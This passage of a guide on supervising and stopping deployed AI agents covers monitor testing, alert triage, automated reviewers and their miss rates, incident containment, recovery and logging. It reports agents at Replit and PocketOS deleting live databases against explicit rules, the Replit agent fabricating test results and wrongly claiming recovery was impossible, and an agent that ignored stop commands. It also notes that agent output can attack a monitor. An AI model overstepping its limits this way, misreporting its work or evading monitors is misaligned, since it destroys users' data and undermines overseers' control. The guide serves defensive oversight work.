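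Practice 4 is for operators to red-team their monitors by having people and AI systems try to make them fail. Operators should also keep agents from accessing the monitors and their logs, and assume that an agent's output may contain material that attacks the monitor reading it. Anthropic applied a similar precaution to the automated reviewer in Claude Code. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to approve a bad action.

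A useful test measures how often the monitor raises an alert, how long the alert takes to reach a person and whether that person can act. The operator replays recorded or invented harmful runs, mixed with ordinary ones, in a safe copy of the system. Twenty harmful examples are too few to establish much, because a monitor that catches 18 of them (90%) could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. The operator should repeat the test after changing either the monitor or the agent, since a new tool may produce activity that no existing rule covers.

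### A thousand alerts a day

Even good monitors can produce more alerts than people can read. Suppose a large company runs agents 200,000 times a day and one run in 10,000 is harmful, so there are 20 harmful runs a day. Its monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless runs.

- Harmful runs flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Harmless runs flagged: 199,980 × 0.005 ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,018 alerts, of which 1.8% are real
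- Review time at five minutes each: about 85 hours a day

That is full-time work for about 12 people, each reviewing for seven hours a day, and two harmful runs still raise no alert. The monitor's error rate on harmless runs is small, but those runs outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so they account for nearly all the alerts.

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would catch about two more harmful runs and leave the workload almost unchanged. Cutting the share of harmless runs flagged from 0.5% to 0.1% would reduce the queue to about 218 alerts, or 18 hours of work. But a monitor that flags fewer harmless runs usually misses more harmful ones.

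Suppose the company employs six reviewers. If they take alerts in no particular order, they read about half of the queue and find nine of the 18 real cases on an average day. Now suppose the monitor also scores each alert, and 15 of the 18 real cases are among the 200 highest-scoring alerts. The six reviewers can read those 200 in under three hours. They find more cases and, perhaps more importantly, find them sooner.

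The other three real cases are among 818 low-scoring alerts. The reviewers should read a random sample of these alerts, or they won't learn what the score gets wrong. They should rank alerts by the time left as well as by probability. A doubtful payment that goes out in ten minutes may deserve attention before a near-certain breach that can wait until the afternoon.

Reviewers can save time by grouping false alarms that have the same cause. Perhaps 600 of the false alarms come from 12 ordinary causes, such as a supplier's new web address. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each group, opening several examples and confirming the cause, which takes three hours for all 12. The remaining 418 alerts take about 35 hours, so the daily work falls from 85 hours to 38. But the reviewer could close a harmful run along with the harmless ones it resembles. The alerts in a group should therefore share a checked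 cause, not just a similar message, and the reviewer should take out any run with unusual amounts or recipients.

Neither method helps with the two harmful runs that raised no alert. Random reading worked well for the common faults in the refund shop, but a random sample of 1,000 of the 198,982 runs without an alert has only about a 1% chance of including one of these two. For harm this rare, the company has to use planted tests to estimate how much the monitor misses, and use complaints, canaries and the records of affected systems to find the actual misses.

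### Why people stop looking

The company's reviewers face another difficulty. Someone who closes every alert without reading it will be right 98.2% of the time.

Psychologists studied this situation long before there were AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants and aircraft whose designers had automated as much as they could, leaving people to watch the automation and take over when it failed. She pointed out that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. They also lose the skills needed to take over, because they seldom practise them. A reliable system may therefore require more operator training than an unreliable one.

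Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic alarm still needs human monitoring, since someone must notice when it stops working. She doubted that making operators write down readings would keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The same could happen with the written reasons operators give for closing alerts, so even forty entries reading "checked, no issue" would be weak evidence that anyone had examined the alerts carefully.

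Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears mainly when people are doing several tasks at once and shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. In one experiment, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They did much better when watching the engines was their only task.

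The review also describes automation bias, in which people rely on an aid instead of checking for themselves. They miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow its advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. Ruth made the first kind of mistake when she missed the second $60 refund.

These experiments used cockpit and control-room tasks, so they don't show how often people who review agents make errors, but they do suggest how to organise the work. An hour reserved for reading alerts is probably more useful than a day of glancing at them between phone calls. Supervisors can also plant a few known test cases in the queue and count how many the reviewers find, as airports do with false images of weapons on X-ray screens.

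Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested supervision of AI agents more directly in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). They had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks with different risks, including booking flights and making card payments. Agents worked well when the plan was good and people took part where needed, but participants too easily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. The participants were using an assistant for set tasks, and were not professional operators with their own money at stake.

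The everyday version of the problem is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve action after action stop paying close attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission requests, and says the constant clicking causes this fatigue. The 93% alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how often people accept harmful requests, and whether they do so more often at the end of the day.

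Users also find ways to avoid approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so that permission covers almost anything. An approval rule so burdensome that users bypass it can leave an organisation with less oversight than a looser rule they would follow.

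### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what users do when an agent is in ordinary service. Using traffic from late 2025 to early 2026, the company followed whole sessions in Claude Code and examined 998,481 individual tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the activity because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the underlying data.

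Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

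Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the same rise in interventions, and says in a heading that these users don't intervene much more often.

Part of the increase in interruptions may replace earlier approvals since, as Anthropic notes, someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. The study also doesn't establish what the interruptions prevented. An interruption to change the colour of a button may count the same as one that saves a database. The least and most experienced users may also have differed from the start. All of them signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a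 day.

People supervised agents less on harder tasks. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Approving every action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January. That is longer than the half hour Bainbridge gives as the limit for effective monitoring when little happens, and few users are likely to watch the screen throughout.

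Most actions carried little risk. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million, though, that is about 8,000 actions. Anthropic could not always distinguish real actions from tests, and it could not see any review that customers did in their own systems.

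On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help when the model is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong, because then it will not ask.

Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. It suggests judging oversight by whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. The company sells the agent and would benefit from lighter approval rules, but its argument is still convincing for code edits, which programmers can inspect and undo. The argument is much weaker for payments and messages, because stepping in doesn't help once it is too late to stop them.

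### Automated review at OpenAI

OpenAI tried to reduce approvals without removing the check. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. Under the default settings, an action beyond the sandbox needs the user's approval. In the system that Trębacz and colleagues describe, a second agent approves or denies the action instead, after considering what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. If it denies the action, it gives the reason so that the first agent can look for a safer method.

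Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review.
- 720 needed a decision, and the reviewer approved 713 of them.
- Of the seven denied actions, four led to a safer alternative and three stopped for the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, compared with three times under automated review. At 30 seconds per request, those 720 approvals would have taken six hours. OpenAI describes the reduction in interruptions as roughly 200-fold, and the proportions vary with the task and settings.

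In a March 2026 sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI rightly treats this figure as a measure of usability. The company compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, and tired users approve things they shouldn't. Close agreement with users shows that the reviewer won't annoy them, but not that it stops harm.

In separate safety tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an overeager agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of invented prompt-injection attacks in three categories, but this rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues added other categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough, and researchers often agreed.

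Since the tests used invented cases, they can't show how often the reviewer errs in real work. They also leave out the 92.8% of actions that stayed in the sandbox. OpenAI confirms in its developer documentation that the reviewer does not run on routine actions permitted in the sandbox. A badly chosen sandbox could therefore make the arrangement unsafe, however good the reviewer is.

### Handing the watching to models

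Many practitioners doubt that human approval is worthwhile. Budichenko, in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, says such oversight "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp suggestions. The slides cite no study to support this, but the general case for using models as monitors is strong. Models can check an action before it runs, and they don't tire. They can also search more material than any team of people could read. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data for its review of recent agent incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

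The best published evidence of how these monitors fail comes from Claude Code's automated reviewer. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders the blocked actions. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

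If a company with 200,000 daily runs got the same rates for whole runs, adding the second stage to the quick one would cut false alarms from about 17,000 a day to about 800. It would also raise the number of harmful runs missed each day from about one to between three and four. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured single actions. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

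In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had permitted the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as consent to overwrite shared history. A faster or cheaper model wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the missing fact is what the user meant. The user can clarify this in a few seconds, provided that the system asks before it acts.

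The more harmful actions an agent attempts, the more likely it is that at least one gets through. If each of three attempts has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 43% (1 − 0.83³). This is a good reason to stop an agent after repeated denials. Claude Code hands the session to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if nobody is available. OpenAI's system also stops after repeated denials.

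A reviewer that examines one action at a time has further limits. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, identified several in a basic design of this kind, according to The Indian Express. The monitoring criteria may not cover the action, the monitor may never receive it, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it after a correct alert. Agents may also evade monitors. Arora adds that some harm is visible only across a group of agents. Ten refund agents could each send $60 to the same card without exceeding their individual limits, so the shop needs a check on total payments per card.

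Models can find failures nobody thought to list by reviewing past conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user had become unhappy, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Newer models judged the severity of problems better than older ones, so this kind of review may improve. But a review after the fact can't prevent the first case, and an agent working overnight may have no user whose unhappiness would reveal a fault. A signal that only doubled the odds would do little for the company with 20 harmful runs a day, since 1 in 5,000 flagged runs would be harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all runs.

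People are therefore too slow for some of the work. A model or a simple rule should block or pause an agent when there is no time for a person to decide and a mistaken pause would do little harm. But in the invented company, a monitor that paused every run it flagged would stop about 1,000 harmless runs a day, making customers wait. That delay may be acceptable for a refund but not for dispatching an ambulance.

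People are still needed to set the scope, decide unclear cases, test the monitor and judge whether the agent may continue after a pause. Some organisations are also legally required to provide human oversight. A person employed only to click "approve" on whatever the model has already cleared would meet none of these needs, and the experiments on complacency suggest that the person would soon stop reading what they approve.

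The monitor may also fail while the agent keeps running. The October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages as well as unwanted activity, according to The Vanguard USA. A sensible policy for the refund shop might let the agent keep looking up orders during an outage but stop it from sending money until someone has retested the monitor.

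## Stopping an agent, limiting the damage and restarting

When an agent misbehaves, its operator has to decide how much to shut down to stop the harm without needlessly interrupting work that is going well. The operator also has to keep the evidence, repair the damage and decide when the agent may run again.

### Five ways to intervene

The refund shop has five main options, listed here from mildest to strongest:

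| Intervention | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A single tool call, such as a $450 refund | The run, which may continue with a different action | One customer may have to wait for staff |
| Pause a run | Further steps in that run | Other runs, jobs already sent to other systems, and valid credentials | One unfinished case, which someone must resume or close |
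| Revoke credentials | New actions that need the revoked key, whichever program holds it | The agent's process, and tools that use other keys | Anything else that shares the key stops working |
| Stop similar agents | Runs with the same model, prompt, tool or suspected fault | Agents that nobody recognised as similar, and queued jobs | Much of the agent's ordinary work |
| Take the service offline | New requests and all current runs | Payments that the payment company has already accepted | Every customer loses the service, and work in progress may be lost |

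Refusing an action is enough if the harness has caught an isolated mistake. But if the mistake comes from a prompt that every run shares, the other runs can still repeat it after one is paused.

Revoking an agent's key also cuts off anything else that uses it. If a shop's checkout shares the key, for example, sales stop too. This is a good reason to follow TechRadar's recommendation to give every agent its own short-lived credential, limited to the access it needs.

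Operators can also restrict an agent without stopping it. *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a post by Kovrr, which sells risk software, lists cutting outgoing network connections and making a data store read-only as ways to do this. With read-only access to orders and no payment key, the refund agent could still tell customers when their parcels arrived.

The control that stops an agent has to work regardless of how the model responds. AI Investigations (2026), an online collection of response playbooks, describes a case where an agent kept deleting material despite repeated stop commands, until the operator killed the process at the machine. A command typed into the agent's chat window is only more text for the model to process, whereas a pause in the harness prevents the next tool call whatever the model outputs.

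### What keeps running after the process ends

In the earlier example, the refund agent starts paying $60 a minute to the wrong people at two in the morning. Suppose the operator on call ends its process at 2:20. By then the agent has requested 20 refunds worth $1,200. The payment company has paid 15 of them, and the other five are in a queue. A different program runs that queue, so those five will still go out unless someone cancels them.

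The agent's payment key also still works, so another copy of the agent, or anyone who has stolen the key, could use it. Lebanon24 reports that in October 2026 OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys to outside providers had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. This was a leak of credentials and not an agent acting uninstructed, but the remedy is the same. The account owner has to revoke the key with the company that issued it, because deleting the agent's copy doesn't stop the key from working.

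Some agents start sub-agents, helper agents that each handle part of a task. Sub-agents may run on other computers and keep running after the main process ends. RockCyber, a security consultancy, warns that a sub-agent can inherit permissions that the user never meant to grant. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop thought isolating one computer might not contain an agent that can reach several services. They wanted more work on containment based on what an agent is authorized to do.

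An agent stopped partway through a transaction may repeat it after restarting. For example, if the process ends after the payment company accepts a refund but before the shop's database records it, the refund still looks unpaid, and a restarted agent could pay the customer twice. The operator therefore needs to compare the payment company's records with the shop's before anyone resumes the work. Many servers restart a crashed program automatically, so the operator also has to switch that off.

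Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access and is doing nothing. It also recommends testing agents that work as a team. About 700 of OpenAI's research agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so stopping one would have made little difference. For its drill, the refund shop could try a harmless order lookup with the revoked key, then watch the payment company's records for an hour.

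### What an operator can undo

The five queued refunds are reversible because the operator can cancel them, and nobody outside the shop will notice. The 15 completed payments are harder to undo and call for compensation, a new action that makes up for some or all of the harm without erasing what happened. The shop can ask the recipients to return the money and credit any sellers who bore the cost, but a seller may already have missed a bill.

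Suppose the agent also emailed each wrong recipient the name and address of the customer who should have received the refund. The shop could apologise, but it couldn't undo the disclosure to 20 strangers. If one of those customers was hiding from a violent former partner, no payment would make up for it.

| Action | Can the shop reverse it? | Can it compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queue a refund | Yes, until the payment goes out | Not needed if cancelled in time |
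| Pay a refund to the wrong card | Only if the recipient or a bank returns the money | Usually |
| Delete order records | Yes, if a separate and recent backup works | Partly, by rebuilding them from other records |
| Disclose a private address | No | Sometimes not at all |

An action can become harder to undo over time. A queued refund is harder to reverse once the money leaves, and a deletion becomes permanent when the last backup is gone. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season. If no copy survives, the editors will have to redo the work.

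Before launch, the operator should sort the agent's tools by these differences and test whether each action labelled "reversible" can be reversed. A backup that nobody has restored may not work. During an incident, the operator should deal first with actions that nobody can reverse or compensate for, even if other faults involve more money.

### Replit, July 2025

Operators can misjudge what is recoverable, especially if they ask the agent that caused the damage. This happened to Jason Lemkin in July 2025 while he was building an application for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He was using a commercially available agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want.

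Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to make no changes. He had warned it eleven times in capital letters, by SaaStr's count. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design made the freeze impossible to enforce. Lemkin also had not realised that development work and the live application shared one database, which gave the agent direct access to live data.

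On the ninth day, after some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match what happened. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

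The agent was also wrong about recovery. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) was impossible. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. SaaStr says that the false answer nearly prevented the recovery and that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. An operator told by an agent that recovery is impossible should ask the platform's support staff and try a restore on a separate copy.

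Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". The count of warnings and most of the conversation come from Lemkin. Within 72 hours, Masad announced several changes:

- Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and limit the agent to development by default.
- Users would be able to restore an earlier state with one click.
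- The agent would have access to the company's documentation on recovery.
- A planning-only mode would let users discuss changes without the agent making any.

According to Replit's documentation, published applications now normally use a production database, while the editor works on a separate development one. This separation would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

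Replit and SaaStr disagreed more about the freeze. Masad said Replit had heard the complaint and offered the planning mode, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. That doubt seems justified, because a user who leaves planning mode to fix one fault lets the agent make changes again. A real freeze has to block every write in every mode.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later, another company lost live data to a coding agent in ordinary use. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. On 24 April 2026 the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials.

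NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* gives Crane's account of what followed. The agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the backups in the same place, so a single request removed both in nine seconds.

The project's written rules prohibited deletion without permission. But a key that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses could also be used to delete storage, and Crane says Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. No operator could have intervened in nine seconds. The realistic protections were to refuse the request or to delay deletions by a day or two.

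By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Staff started rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

At first PocketOS seemed to have only a three-month-old full backup. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days after the deletion. As with Replit, the first estimate of the loss was too high. Rebuilding the bookings by hand was still sensible, because the rental firms needed them that weekend. But when the old data came back, someone would have had to reconcile it with what staff had entered in the meantime.

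Crane blamed the tools and the speed at which the industry connects agents to live systems. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes him as saying this "isn't a story about one bad agent". Many people online thought Crane had been a careless customer, and Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that they blamed him.

Anthropic had not responded when Geo News published its report, so the details of what the agent did come largely from Crane's posts and from text the agent produced afterwards. Even if his account is accurate, it supports both criticisms. PocketOS could have kept a powerful key away from the agent, and a host that stores backups beside the original data puts its customers at risk of losing both through a single mistake.

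### Cleaning up without losing the evidence

Repairing the damage quickly can destroy the best record of what happened. A Replit rollback reverts database changes and the AI conversation as well as code, according to the company's description quoted in The Stack. An operator who rolls back before copying the conversation may recover the customers' data but lose the explanation of what went wrong. Ending a process can also erase the agent's context and anything else held only in memory.

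Waiting is dangerous as well. Microsoft advises responders to give priority to containment and points out that a fault can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person sees the first. The operator can reduce the conflict by removing the agent's ability to act while leaving its memory intact. In the refund shop, the order might be:

1. Hold outgoing refunds at the payment company and revoke the agent's payment key. This stops the losses without ending the process.
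2. Freeze the affected run and its sub-agents, and pause similar agents. If a vendor hosts the agent, ask it to preserve the trajectory.
3. Note the time. Copy the trajectory, the queue and the state of the computer to a place that the agent can't alter.
4. Cancel the queued refunds, end the process and switch off automatic restarts.
5. Use the payment company's records to list every affected order, then reverse or compensate for each refund.
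6. Rebuild anything the agent may have altered, and restore the service only after testing it.

Sometimes there is no time to preserve evidence first. If the agent is emailing private addresses to strangers and the operator has no quicker way to block the emails, they should kill the process and accept the loss of evidence. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* recommends the most destructive kind of shutdown only when letting the agent continue would do more harm than losing the evidence.

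A shop can stop an agent quickly without losing much of its logs if the harness copies every step to separate storage as it happens. Killing the process then loses only the record of the current step.

### Practices 6 and 7 of the October document

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 follows the same general course. Practice 5 covers evidence, practice 6 covers shutting down unwanted activity, and practice 7 covers recovery. Deployers can use most of this advice.

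Under practice 6, operators should shut down affected trajectories automatically and pause similar agents. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* says that whether to pause similar agents depends on how serious the incident is, and that the pause gives the operator time to strengthen controls. Operators should also revoke credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove anything that could let the activity resume, such as hidden communication channels. According to The Vanguard USA, shutdown policies should also cover control failures and tampering with monitors.

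Practice 7 sets conditions for starting again. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness, software environment and tool settings
- patch or report any weakness that the agent exploited
- check that monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown controls and permission limits all work
- check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident
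- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and prepare a report on the incident

Senior leadership must be satisfied with the level of risk before runs, evaluations or deployments start or resume. In the refund shop, the head of customer service, who owns the agent, would make that decision. The engineer who repaired the agent should supply the test results but not approve the restart, because people are poor judges of whether their own repairs are complete.

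An engineer can test the new controls by replaying the incident. Suppose the agent paid the wrong people because the harness never compared the refund card with the card used for the purchase. The engineer adds that check, connects the new harness to a dummy payment service, and sends the 20 recorded requests through it. The harness should refuse the first request. If it only stops the agent after the fifth, the shop has limited the loss to five refunds but hasn't fixed the fault.

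The engineer also has to replay ordinary cases, since a harness that refuses every refund would pass the first test. He should then vary the incident by changing the amounts, spreading the requests over a day or splitting them between two agents, because a control that blocks only an exact repeat would give the shop false confidence.

Replaying recorded requests gives a repeatable test of the harness, because the requests stay the same. If the whole agent is run again, the model may respond differently to the same email, so 20 clean reruns are encouraging but still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95% confidence). The harness check therefore deserves more trust than a reworded prompt that worked 20 times.

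Under Practice 7, if an incident happens during training, laboratories should also make sure that the correction doesn't reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, penalising only the actions that a monitor detects could teach the model to do the same thing where it isn't monitored. A shop that rents a finished model has no training to correct, but it should report the incident to the provider.

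After approval, the shop could restore the agent's authority in stages, as it did at launch, starting with a day of order lookups only.

### When stopping does harm

PocketOS's customers suffered because they lost a service they depended on, and a deliberate shutdown could have hurt them in much the same way. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change may also leave the system in a worse state than letting it finish, and pausing one that dispatches ambulances could lead to deaths.

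This is a serious objection to any rule that operators should always stop an agent when in doubt. A simple comparison helps. The operator should stop the agent if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that something is wrong, H is the hourly harm if it is, and C is the hourly cost of stopping. A refund agent with the fault described above loses $3,600 an hour. If pausing it costs the shop $36 an hour in overtime and annoyed customers, the operator should pause it whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1%.

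Suppose a faulty dispatch agent would delay 40 ambulances an hour, but switching it off would delay 20. The operator would need to be more than 50% sure of the fault to justify switching it off. If trained dispatchers can take over at once and only two ambulances are delayed, the threshold falls to 5%. A good fallback therefore softens the effects of a shutdown and also lets the operator stop the agent earlier, on weaker evidence.

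The figures for H and C will be rough, but operators should first estimate them before an incident, not during one. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline takes an hour. He was discussing attackers who use AI agents, but the delay would do as much harm when an operator needs to stop its own agent. RockCyber calls a containment step "a meeting, not a control" if nobody has authorised it in advance.

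Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends preparing a decision tree before anything goes wrong, showing what the team can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, says every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The refund shop therefore needs to know who would answer emails by hand if the agent were off for a month.

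The shop could agree that anyone on duty may pause the agent without asking, that only its owner may restart it, and that customers will get an automatic message promising a reply within two working days. The agreement should also include the automatic pause after five refunds in five minutes. Larger organisations have more to decide. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that the industry's published safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

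Agreeing thresholds beforehand answers much of the objection, but some stops will still be mistaken. A faulty batch of kettles could trigger the automatic pause, and so could a malicious customer who floods the shop with requests. The operator needs a quick way to confirm a false alarm and get the owner's approval to resume. The people who take over from the agent also need practice, since a dispatcher who hasn't assigned an ambulance for a year may be slow enough to cause more than the estimated two delays an hour.

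## What the logs must capture

After stopping an agent, an operator works out what it did mainly from the log, the time-stamped record that software makes as events occur. To explain the double refund at the shop, for example, Ruth needed to know what the harness had sent and what it had received in reply. If the log had contained only one line for a $60 refund, she could not have told whether a reply had been lost or the model had chosen to pay twice.

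tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics*, a post on a personal engineering blog, describes a worse case. A customer complains about a six-day-old refund that he never asked for, and the log names the refund agent as the actor. Since then, the company's staff have edited the prompt four times, switched to another model and rebuilt the index that supplies documents to the prompt. The harness had also trimmed the conversation to fit the model's limit. The company can prove that its agent paid the refund, but it can't find out why. The case is only an illustration, though every change in it is routine.

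### The questions an investigator asks

The easiest way to decide what to log is to start from what somebody will want to know later.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Which run did this, and what started it? | Run number, and the number of the parent run if another agent started it |
| Which agent acted, and for whom? | Agent's identity, the credential it used, and the user |
| Which version was running? | Exact versions of the model, harness and scope, with the model's settings |
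| What instructions and information did the model have? | System prompt (the standing instructions) and the full context at each step |
| What did the model write before it acted? | Reasoning trace, if the provider supplies one |
| What did it try to do, and what happened? | Tool calls with their arguments, results and errors |
| What did the harness stop? | Refused actions and the rule behind each refusal |
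| Did a person agree to it? | Approver's name, decision, time and the evidence on the screen |
| In what order did things happen? | Start and end times, and a sequence number |

The parent run's number links a sub-agent's run to the run that started it. Suppose the refund agent asks a sub-agent to assess a photograph of a kettle, and the sub-agent wrongly reports that the lid is cracked. Without the link, someone investigating the refund would find a decision that was sensible given the report, but couldn't trace the report to the run that produced it.

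A version name often doesn't identify the exact text of a prompt. tianpan.co points out that a colleague can correct a prompt called "v3.1" and publish it again under the same name. The harness can tell such versions apart by storing each one once and writing its hash into every log entry. A hash is a short code of fixed length computed from the text, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code.

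The logs must also record the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. An investigator who reruns a case at a temperature of 0.4 instead of the original 0.2 may get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the provider has changed the model.

Merged logs can show events in the wrong order if the systems' clocks disagree. Ruth's two refunds were eleven seconds apart. If the payment company's clock ran 15 seconds ahead of the shop's, the first payment would seem to come after the second request. The shop should synchronise its clocks and note any difference it can't remove. CISA published a logging guide for US federal agencies in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports CISA's warning that logs sent correctly may still be useless in an incident if they arrive late, have unreliable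 timestamps or survive only as summaries.

People also need to find the right entry. Monitoring software usually sorts records by run and time, but an investigator often starts with a customer or an order. Ruth had a seller's complaint about one kettle, so she needed to search the log by order number.

### One step as a log entry

This is how the harness might have recorded the first of the two refund requests behind that complaint:

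```
sequence                      2
started                       2026-10-24 14:03:07.412 UTC
ended                         2026-10-24 14:03:17.415 UTC
run                           run-7f21
parent_run                    none
agent                         refund-agent
credential                    pay-refund-04
user                          customer-3318
order                         88214
scope_version                 6
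harness_version               2.8.1
gen_ai.request.model          examplemodel-2026-08-14
settings                      temperature 0.2, seed not set
gen_ai.system_instructions    stored text 9c1e
context                       stored texts 9c1e, 41b7, d06a, 77f3, e2c8
reasoning_trace               stored text 5ab0 (provider's summary)
tool                          issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.id           call-2
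gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    order 88214, 60.00 USD, original card
harness_decision              allowed: amount within 200 USD limit
approval                      not required
result                        no reply after 10 seconds, outcome unknown
```

Codes such as 9c1e are shortened hashes of texts that the harness stores elsewhere. The five texts in the context are the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email, the agent's order lookup and the order record it returned.

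The last line is the most useful one for Ruth. The harness had received no reply, so it recorded "outcome unknown" where many programs would write "failed". Anyone reading the entry can see that they need to check with the payment company. The line for the harness's decision is also useful because it mentions only the amount, which shows that the harness had not checked the age of the order. The engineer didn't add that check until Monday.

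### What the model received

Operators can easily save the wrong version of a conversation. A customer service system keeps each message as somebody wrote it, whereas the harness assembles a new context for every model call. In doing so, it may:

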